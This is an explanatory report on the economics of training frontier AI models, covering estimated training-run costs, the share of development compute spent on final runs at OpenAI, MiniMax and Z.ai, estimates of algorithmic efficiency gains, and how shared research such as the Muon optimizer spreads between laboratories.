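Developers of the leading 2026 models do not usually publish what their training runs cost or how much compute they used. Anthropic made a partial exception in December, when co-founder Sam McCandlish said in an X post that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some considerably fewer (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He acknowledged that disclosing this would put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made the same disclosure and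 added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. The 10²⁶ limit includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*.

The cost formula gives a rough price for a training run at this limit. An H800 or H100 chip performs at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in Denain and Wu's default 16-bit format. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations would take about 112 million chip-hours and cost $225 million. Across their ranges for utilisation and price, the cost would be between $120 million and $560 million. The run would be about thirty times the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

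Even that range may be too high or too low. Anthropic trains partly on newer chips and on other companies' designs, which may do more computation per dollar. But reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts one token at a time. A model that had a lot of reinforcement learning would therefore cost more than a pre-trained one with the same number of operations.

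The limit also covers only "most" of the year's Claude models. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more without contradicting the statement. So $225 million is a plausible ceiling for an ordinary 2026 Claude release, but nobody outside the company knows the figure for its strongest models.

Cottier and colleagues forecast from their trend that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. Extending the trend from GPT-4's $40 million in 2023 gives an amortised cost of about $550 million for 2026. Rental prices are about twice as high as amortised costs, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would have an amortised cost of perhaps $110 million. Most Claude models therefore seem to have cost much less than the trend for the largest runs. This does not disprove the forecast, which concerns only the most expensive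 models, but it shows that a developer can now release highly capable models without spending close to the record amount on each.

### Final runs as a share of development compute

Denain and Wu asked how much of a company's development compute goes into the final training runs of the models it releases. Epoch AI had already estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on final training runs, including the one for GPT-4.5. Companies seldom disclose such figures, and this was the only estimate until January 2026, when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong. Their listing documents reported what each had spent on compute for research and development.

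To compare that spending with final runs, Denain and Wu estimated how many operations went into each company's published models and priced those operations with the formula above. A company pays for a model's development some months before releasing it, so they matched each period of spending with models released about a quarter later.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
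| Models counted | Released models such as GPT-4.5 | Released in 2025 | Released October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Source for spending | Epoch AI's earlier estimate | Listing documents | Listing documents |
| Development compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | About $480 million | About $32 million | About $27 million |

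The percentages are less precise than they look. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times, each time drawing utilisation and price at random from plausible ranges, along with the number of operations where a developer had disclosed too little. They describe the resulting error bars as wide for all three companies. They also give inconsistent ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Halving the utilisation doubles the estimated cost, so the discrepancy matters for any model that had a lot of reinforcement learning.

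MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one product, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax had not disclosed enough about it for a firm estimate, but Denain and Wu put its training cost at $18 million (90% interval $5 million to $51 million), or about 40% of the company's training compute for 2025. They thought 40% was reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%), which is close to the figures for OpenAI and Z.ai. But 12.2% is too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final training from the numerator and leaves the research behind Hailuo in the denominator. The true share for MiniMax's other models is probably between 12% and 23%.

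The MiniMax figure is also hard to reconcile with a separate Epoch AI breakdown of company spending. Denain and Wu give $141 million of development compute for the last quarter of 2024 and the first nine months of 2025, while the breakdown attributes $142 million to those nine months alone. Both can be true only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in the last quarter of 2024. If the nine-month figure is right, the company spent more than $141 million over those four quarters, and its share for final runs was below 22.6%.

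Z.ai's 12.3% share for final runs is probably somewhat too high as well. Its $216 million covers fees to outside computing providers but not the hardware it owns, so its total development compute was somewhat higher.

All three figures are shares of spending, and the shares of computation would be different. Engineers keep the chips as busy as they can during a final run. Experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer useful operations. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of operations than of spending, which matters when drafting a legal threshold in either unit.

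Even with these uncertainties, the finding that final training runs use less than half of development compute looks solid. Final runs would make up half of OpenAI's development compute only if Epoch AI had underestimated their cost by a factor of five. The finding also held for all the companies studied, which vary widely in size and are based in two countries. Denain and Wu also looked for signs that companies behind the frontier save on experiments by learning from the leaders, but three companies were too few to tell.

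The shares imply that development compute cost about 4 times as much as final runs at MiniMax, 8 times as much at Z.ai and 10 times as much at OpenAI. Cottier and colleagues had assumed 1.2 to 4 times, but their range covers the work leading to a single model, while a company's yearly total also includes basic research and models that it never releases. Experiments may also have become a larger part of the work since GPT-3. Even so, multiplying a published final-run cost by two or three probably still gives much less than the full cost of development.

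### What companies disclose about their spending

Epoch AI's breakdown also compares companies' spending on compute with their other expenses. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the companies' listing documents. Anthropic's figures are less certain because they come from reports in The Information, a technology news outlet, and partly from projections that the company had made by December 2025.

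| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute to serve customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included above | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Development compute was the largest item for all three. Staff made up about a quarter of combined spending on staff and development compute at MiniMax, and slightly more at Z.ai. These shares are a little below the 29–49% that Cottier and colleagues found for models up to 2023, although the newer figures count all employees, not just researchers. Salaries are still not a trivial expense, but spending on compute has grown faster.

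Total compute budgets have since grown far beyond these amounts. In November 2026, Josh You reported in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reported that OpenAI's spending was growing about threefold a year and that the company had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

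These budgets include more than training costs. At the price calculated above, Anthropic's spending in that quarter would pay for more than forty runs of 10²⁶ operations. Much of it presumably went to serving customers, which took about two-fifths of the company's compute spending in 2025. The rest had to cover experiments as well as final runs.

Anthropic has also begun to publish how it divides its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed compute allocation as one of three measurements that would let the public follow AI development. In the first snapshot Anthropic released, which covers the week of 13–20 July, safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute and research carried out by AI systems used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research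 Compute in July* (2026).

These figures break down development compute by purpose. An outsider could not use them to repeat Denain and Wu's comparison, which requires the split between final runs and everything else. A single week would also be too short for that comparison, because a large final run may occupy much of a company's hardware one month and be over the next.

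## How much compute better methods save

The cost of training a model to a given level of ability depends on chip prices, chip utilisation and the number of operations needed. Developers keep reducing that number by finding better architectures, training settings and data. This has cut the cost faster than improvements in chips have, but estimates of how fast the number falls range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year.

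### Holding ability fixed

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of ability with the methods available at a given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains it with a curve that plots a model's ability against its training compute. A better method shifts the curve to the left, so a developer can reach the same ability with less compute or greater ability with the same compute.

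The compute-equivalent gain measures how much compute a better method saves. If the old method needs compute C to reach a given level of performance and the new one needs C/f, the gain is f. A gain of 4 means the new method needs a quarter of the compute.

People use estimates of compute savings to answer two different questions. The first is about catch-up progress, meaning how soon another developer can match an existing model's performance with a tenth of the compute. Anyone with release dates, test scores and compute estimates can measure this directly. The second is about frontier progress, meaning how much the strongest models gain from better methods at a given amount of compute. This is harder to measure because it depends on what the old methods would have achieved at a scale where nobody used them.

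A developer can estimate how much compute its better methods save at the frontier from its scaling curves, which outsiders rarely have. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Its 2025 curve implies that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3.

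Catch-up is probably the faster of the two, because a follower knows that the level can be reached, may know something about how to reach it, and can sometimes train on the leader's outputs.

### Three estimates

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard historical estimate, which is that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to the compute falling by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The paper fitted scaling laws that allowed methods to improve over time, using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, WikiText and Penn Treebank. The estimate covers only pre-training and ends before reasoning models appeared, so it is a poor guide to the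 current rate.

Later researchers needed a different measure of ability, because strong models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They then assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k ln F + b

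Here k is how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods, including the data. Estimating k requires models of different sizes built with the same recipe, and only three families, all from Meta, had enough data. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If b rises by that much and C stays the same, ln F must fall by 0.297/0.168, so the compute needed falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

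The result depends heavily on k. Taken separately, the first two Llama families would give factors of 5 and 4, and Llama 3.1 would give 20. The full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis by a member of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several levels on the index, the author identified the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to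 estimate how fast that minimum fell. The median rate across levels was a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted by how much the author trusted each level's data was 57, rounded up to 60 in the title.

| | 2012–2023 estimate | December 2025 estimate at the frontier | December 2025 estimate of catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of ability | Prediction of text in two collections | 38 benchmarks on one scale | Index of ten benchmarks |
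| Models | 2012 to 2023 | Up to late 2025 | 2023 to 2025 |
| Method | Scaling laws that change with time | Effect of compute from three model families, then change in quality of methods | Falling minimum compute at each level |
| Post-training gains | Excluded | Included | Included |
| Yearly fall in compute | Factor of 3 | Factor of 6 | Factor of 16 to 60 |
| Uncertainty | 1.8 to 5.3 | 1 to 50 | 2 to 200 for the year ahead |

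The two 2025 estimates also treat distilled models differently. Ho and colleagues excluded them because their training compute does not include the compute used for their teachers. MIRI's author included them, reasoning that followers will in practice use whatever models are available to them. Including them seems right for estimating catch-up, as long as readers don't take the result as the compute needed to reach the same level without a teacher.

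Some of the fall in training compute also reflects a shift of work from training to use. As a check, MIRI compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which reasons before answering, was released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction by a factor of about 40 a year. But the newer model costs more to use, because it produces many more tokens per answer at a similar price per token.

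### The problem of inefficient starting points

If the first model to reach a level used far more compute than necessary, the next model to reach it will make progress look very fast. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in MIRI's data to reach 45 on the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. The fitted rate at that level was a factor of about 30,000 a year, even though nobody had discovered a tenfold improvement that week. At the next level up, the rate was only a factor of 2 a year.

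One critic argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B accounted for most of the headline result. Their developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. The critic wanted separate figures for catching up with models like these and for catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

When MIRI's author reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still considered the method unreliable because its answers varied so much between levels. The critic also pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data, both of which exaggerate progress.

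The critic and MIRI's author disagreed less than the argument suggests. The critic agreed that a factor of 3 was too low for catch-up. The critic forecast that the compute needed to reach the level of DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp would fall by a factor of about 13 in the year after September 2025, and MIRI's author forecast 20. The median of 16 is therefore a better summary of this evidence than 60, which depends on subjective weights and a few extreme levels.

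### A $100 million run two years later

Suppose a final training run costs $100 million, and chip prices and utilisation do not change. The cost of a run is then proportional to the number of operations, so if the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, reaching the same performance after two years costs $100 million divided by r².

| Yearly fall in compute | Share of compute needed after two years | Cost of the run |
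|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 1/9 | $11 million |
| Factor of 6 | 1/36 | $2.8 million |
| Factor of 16 | 1/256 | $390,000 |
| Factor of 60 | 1/3,600 | $28,000 |

At a factor of 3, repeating the run is still a project for a well-funded company. At 60, an individual could pay for it.

The last two rows extend the rates further than the data support. MIRI's data cover less than nine months for every level from 30 upwards, so a two-year projection assumes that a brief and perhaps exceptional pace will continue. Reasoning models spread rapidly during that period, and developers could adopt them only once. The data for level 20, which GPT-4 was the first in the data to pass, cover a much longer period, from March 2023 to July 2025. The compute needed to reach that level fell by a factor of 8.6 a year, which would reduce $100 million to about $1.4 million in two years. This evidence is thin because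 it comes from a single level, but it is the most relevant in the data to a two-year projection.

All these figures are for the final run only and leave out the cost of developing the better methods.

### Gains that grow with scale

The worked example applies the same rate to every developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that assumption. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to account for it method by method.

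They first swapped out components of a small transformer, such as the optimizer and the way it encodes each token's position, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss, or prediction error. Most of the changes saved less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped, so all the tested changes together, including the transformer itself, used compute 7.9 times as efficiently as an LSTM, the type of network language models commonly used before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested methods, the total gain at small scale stayed below a factor of 100.

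They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage increased with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At compute levels typical of 2017, they estimated that it would need about 77 times less.

The scaling laws of the two networks explain the increase. Above a floor that neither can get below, the LSTM's loss falls with compute as aC^(−α) and the transformer's as bC^(−β), where β is larger than α. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute each network needs gives a gain of

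f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

Because α/β is less than 1, the gain rises with C. If α and β were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found a roughly constant gain across scales when they compared an early transformer with a modern one.

Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical figure for notable models in 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data reduced it by a factor of 3.7, and all other improvements by 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 3,360, and the first two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a developer training with 10¹⁶ operations, the total reduction might have been only a factor of 20, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

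Developers of every size could read the transformer paper, but it saved large developers a much bigger share of their compute. A published method can therefore widen the gap between rich and poor laboratories even as it helps both.

The exact multipliers are uncertain. The team applied them to training runs far larger than its experiments, and a slight error in either exponent would change the result a great deal. Researchers have also spent years tuning transformers at scale and very little time tuning LSTMs, which might do better with as much tuning. The total is still a factor of 6.5 below 22,000, and better data may explain part of that gap.

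Scale also affects who can discover a method. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, in which three methods that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5. But multi-query attention, which saves memory, seemed to offer little when researchers tried it on small models in 2019, and became valuable only as models grew. Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may use hundreds of advanced chips, which most other researchers do not have.

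When the gain from a method depends on scale, any yearly rate of efficiency growth depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that adopts mixture-of-experts transformers once and then trains larger ones each year. Its efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Davidson shows a similar effect with the invented company. If it compares its 2025 and 2026 methods at the compute it used in 2025, the gain might be 2.5 instead of 3.3.

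### Kaplan's account of recent progress

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Ho and colleagues had earlier found that growth in compute contributed more than algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023. The two findings are compatible because they cover different periods and the earlier one leaves out reinforcement learning, which now strongly affects what a model can do.

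Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which supports the claim. Some of those models advanced the frontier, so not every advance required a record-sized run. Kaplan also published the pre-training loss of Anthropic's models since the first Claude in 2023. Pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the data include three unreleased models, and the latest, from November, is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's internal measure of ability. But the curve shows loss by date, not by compute, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate a yearly efficiency gain like those above.

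Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers find better methods by running experiments, which use compute, so a company's total use can grow quickly even if it keeps its final training runs below 10²⁶ operations. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish said that as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, progress may accelerate even if training runs hardly grow.

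### Where the savings came from

None of these rates separates better data from better algorithms in the narrow sense. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate them at small scale. They chose a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data gave a gain of 12 and better recipes a gain of 3.7.

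The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year. Because everything in the experiment was public, 1.9 is a rough estimate of the yearly gain that published material alone offered a small developer in pre-training. It may not apply to large developers. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for big models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well, and that better recipes mainly helped by making very large runs possible.

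It is even harder to tell how much of the saving came from shared knowledge. When a second developer matches the first one's performance with a tenth of the compute, it may have read the first one's paper, hired its staff, trained on its model's outputs or found the same method independently. The estimates are based on scores, dates and amounts of compute, which would look the same in all four cases. A factor of 16 a year therefore does not measure how much compute publication saves other developers.

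Some of the most recent methods are almost certainly unpublished. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though Anthropic cannot see their figures. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

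## Whether shared knowledge lowers costs for other developers

Sharing research knowledge could make it cheaper to build a model of a given ability, reduce developers' total spending, or narrow the gap between rich and poor developers. The first effect can occur without the other two, though people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all. Suppose a published method halves the compute needed for every training run. A laboratory that had planned to spend $100 million on a model can now build it for $50 million. If it spends the full $100 million on a better model instead, its spending has not fallen, and a rival that spends $1 billion using the same method still has ten times as much compute.

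### The argument from search costs

Sharing research could lower costs for other developers because most of a developer's compute goes toward finding out what works, and published results can replace some of that search. Denain and Wu conclude that a competitor who learned what works at the frontier could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost.

Final training runs used between about a tenth and a quarter of development compute at the three companies studied, which leaves a lot of other spending that shared knowledge might reduce. Not all of that spending goes to searching for a good recipe, though. A developer that already had a perfect recipe would still have to generate its own synthetic data. The available figures don't separate out the cost of the search, so nobody outside the companies knows how much a well-informed developer could save.

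Comparing the same three companies gives a rough check on whether published results replace search. OpenAI was at the frontier in the period studied, and MiniMax and Z.ai were behind it. If copying removed the search entirely, final training runs would make up nearly all of a follower's development compute.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of development compute spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
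| Other development compute per dollar of final runs | $9.40 | $3.40 | $7.10 |
| Reduction compared with OpenAI | – | 64% | 24% |
| Other development compute in total | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |

Neither follower comes close to 100%, so copying clearly did not remove the need for search. Smaller savings are harder to confirm or rule out. MiniMax's figure falls from 64% to 24% if its final runs exclude its video models, and the error bars are wide enough to include no saving. Any saving may also come partly from training on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, as Anthropic alleges, rather than from anything MiniMax read.

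The check could also miss a real saving, because a company that learns one answer from a paper may spend the money it saved looking for another, which leaves its ratio unchanged. In absolute terms, MiniMax's $109 million was about a fortieth of what OpenAI spent outside final runs. MiniMax probably could not have rediscovered everything it knew about building language models on that budget. But its models were also smaller and weaker than OpenAI's, so the two sums are not directly comparable.

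### How knowledge travels

Papers and code are the most visible ways knowledge spreads between developers. Developers also learn from new employees, gossip and studying how a competitor's product behaves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the most detailed discussion of spillovers between AI laboratories, mentions researchers moving from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral AI, and from universities to companies with far more compute.

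Economists have long regarded staff moves as an important way for technical knowledge to spread. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) reviews this research and notes that the know-how needed to use new information technology is held mostly by the people who work with it, who learn much of it through experience. The research covers companies in general, and frontier laboratories may differ because they pay so much to keep people. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

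Informal leaks are harder to measure. Experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even weak adversaries could feasibly obtain insights through people. They were assessing theft, but honest competitors attend the same parties and conferences and may learn insights there too.

A developer can also learn only that something is possible. Suppose four research directions look equally promising, only one works, and each costs $10 million to test. A laboratory that tries them one at a time until it finds the one that works will spend $25 million on average. If a rumour rules out two of the others, the average falls to $15 million, and a laboratory that already knows the right one spends $10 million. Even vague information can therefore save money, though the laboratory must still make the idea work. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners supposedly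 found easier to attempt once one had managed it.

### Two quick reproductions

In late 2020 AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, far outperformed its rivals in the CASP14 prediction contest. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months. The team knew that AlphaFold 2 worked directly from sets of related protein sequences, used attention, and had a final module that handled rotations in space correctly. According to Epoch AI, the team didn't know the detailed architecture, the loss functions or the training techniques. DeepMind published those on 15 July 2021, the day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

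RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, and AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, or 64 chips running for four weeks, and that AlphaFold 2 took about twice as many operations. The academics who built RoseTTAFold therefore reached most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy with only an outline of DeepMind's method, before a full description was published. This is good evidence that other developers can quickly use partial knowledge, but the estimates cover only training. Nobody has compared what the two teams spent on experiments, or established how long the academics would have taken if DeepMind had revealed nothing.

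Other developers reproduced reasoning models even faster. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 without publishing its training method, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lags were longer than these.

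Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and speculatively estimates 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Pre-training R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, accounted for more than four-fifths of its total, and the o1 estimate is likewise based on the assumption that the base model accounts for nearly all the compute. The tenfold difference therefore mostly reflects base models that the companies had built before anyone could copy o1, and has little to do with copying. How soon R1 followed o1 is better evidence of a spillover, though the speed may partly reflect work that DeepSeek had already begun.

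### Muon in four laboratories' hands

The optimizer Muon is a better-documented case. Jordan, Jin and colleagues released its code publicly in late 2024. In *Muon* (2024), they claimed that it improved sample efficiency by over 30%, so a model could learn as much from fewer tokens, while adding less than 3% to running time. They had compared it with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, on a network of 124 million parameters, and nobody had yet shown that it would work on a large one.

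Moonshot took up the method within months. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, report that its advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more data. Some weights kept growing until they threatened to exceed the range that the number format could represent precisely. The typical size of an update also depended on the shape of the matrix, so that large matrices changed too slowly. Their corrected rule for a matrix W with A rows and B columns is

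W ← W − η(0.2 × √max(A, B) × O + λW)

Here O is Muon's update, η sets the size of each step, and λW shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The square root cancels the effect of the matrix's shape. The factor of 0.2 makes the updates about as large as AdamW's, so a lab can reuse the settings it tuned for AdamW.

With these corrections, Muon matched AdamW's performance using about 52% of the training operations. Moonshot confirmed that the method worked at scale by training Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens, and released its code and checkpoints. Developers who adopted Muon after that didn't have to invent the method or diagnose the two problems, and they could skip much of the tuning.

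Later adopters still had to adapt what others had shared. *Kimi K2* combined Muon with multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek design that compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens. According to PyTorch, the project behind a widely used machine-learning library, Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5 and kept it for GLM-5. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that, with Muon, DeepSeek's design performed worse than the one it was meant to replace, scoring 33.5 against 38.5 on a coding test. Z.ai raised the score to 36.7 by applying Muon separately to each attention head, one of the parallel units that decide which earlier tokens matter. It also changed the number of heads, because DeepSeek had chosen that number to suit the H800 chip.

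DeepSeek then adopted Muon too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits the original post and Moonshot's paper, and describes DeepSeek's own scheme for dividing the optimizer's work among chips. A few months later, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek began splitting the update by head, much as Z.ai had. The paper justifies the change by citing other research on differences between heads, so DeepSeek may have reached the idea independently. DeepSeek, which had supplied an attention design to Moonshot and Z.ai, thus benefited from Moonshot's work to make Muon usable at scale.

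The 52% figure overstates what some adopters would save. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon matched or outperformed AdamW in runs of up to about 5 × 10²² operations, but one kind of layer trained better with AdamW. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that, on small models, Muon did better in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW did better on language with equal training time because Muon's calculations took up more than half of that time. This overhead should matter less in large runs, which use bigger batches, because Muon does its calculation once per batch. With a randomly chosen setting, Muon fell an average of 13.7% short of the best available result, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.

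### What it cost Z.ai to copy an attention design

GLM-5 also uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which selects the relevant earlier tokens instead of comparing every token with every other. Z.ai estimates that this cuts the computation for attention by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts. DeepSeek had added sparse attention to an existing model by training it on another 943.7 billion tokens. Z.ai used 20 billion in its main adaptation stage, and its model performed about as well as the version with ordinary attention.

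Z.ai's adaptation took 20 billion tokens, 98% fewer than DeepSeek's 943.7 billion, but the saving in compute was smaller because Z.ai also tested four alternatives. It trained each on 190 billion tokens, using a model with 9 billion parameters, and all four lost accuracy on long texts. At six operations per parameter per token, those tests took about 4 × 10²² operations, roughly eight times as many as the adaptation itself. DeepSeek's adaptation would have taken about 2 × 10²³ if the model had as many active parameters as V3. Including the tests, Z.ai used something like a fifth of DeepSeek's compute. This estimate leaves out a smaller trial of the sparse attention and whatever compute DeepSeek used to invent it. Not all of the saving came from reading DeepSeek's report, because Z.ai found for itself that 20 billion tokens were enough.

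Z.ai's experience supports the search-cost argument but also shows its limits. A published design can save another developer most of the cost of a component, but a careful developer still checks whether the design suits its own model and whether an alternative would work better. There is fairly strong evidence that shared knowledge lowers the cost of reaching a given ability, but only weak evidence of how much it lowers the total cost of development, because these cases each cover one method or one training run.

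### Where the savings go

A developer that can reach its target for less may simply aim higher. Let p be the price of a unit of effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for the quality of the methods, and suppose developers buy an amount E = kp^(−ε). The number ε measures how strongly they respond to price. They spend

p × E = kp^(1−ε)

When the price of effective compute falls, developers spend less on it if the price elasticity of demand (ε, expressed as a positive number) is below 1, and more if ε is above 1. For example, if better methods halve the price and ε is 0.5, developers buy 1.4 times as much effective compute and spend 29% less. If ε is 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more.

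Competition probably pushes ε up. When every laboratory can read about the same method, one that uses it only to spend less will fall behind those that use it to build better models. In its report, Z.ai says sparse attention allowed it to train a model of 744 billion parameters, about twice the size of GLM-4.5, on 28.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek also increased its training compute, despite switching to an optimizer that Moonshot says halves the compute needed. It trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. That took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times as many as V3.

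The same pattern holds across the industry. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, developers who kept building models of the same ability would have needed two-thirds less compute each year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models has instead grown about fivefold a year.

None of this proves that sharing raised spending. Investors, customers and better chips also encouraged developers to spend more, and there is no comparable industry without publication to use as a comparison. Publication can also prevent waste. If five laboratories would each have run the same $10 million experiment, publishing the first result frees $40 million. The industry then spends less unless the other four laboratories spend that money on something else, as they seem to have done so far.

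Total spending could also fall because developers do less research, which would mean fewer discoveries rather than cheaper ones. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that companies invest too little in research when others can freely use the results, and Epoch AI notes that the same would apply to frontier laboratories if followers could avoid all the cost of experiments by copying. There is very little evidence that sharing reduces developers' total spending, and the growth in spending is mild evidence against it.

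### Whether poorer developers catch up

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In April 2026 Epoch AI concluded that companies that far behind probably couldn't make up the difference by using compute more efficiently. A method that doubles everyone's efficiency doesn't change the ratio between them, so shared knowledge can close the gap only if it helps poor laboratories much more than rich ones.

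Epoch AI doubts that shared knowledge lowers costs for other developers. Rich laboratories also read the academic literature and can copy an open model's methods as easily as anyone. Researchers move to large companies as well as away from them. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving its models. Economic research on other industries also finds modest spillovers. One study found that when companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2–3%. Epoch AI acknowledges that market value is not compute efficiency, but the effect is far smaller than tenfold.

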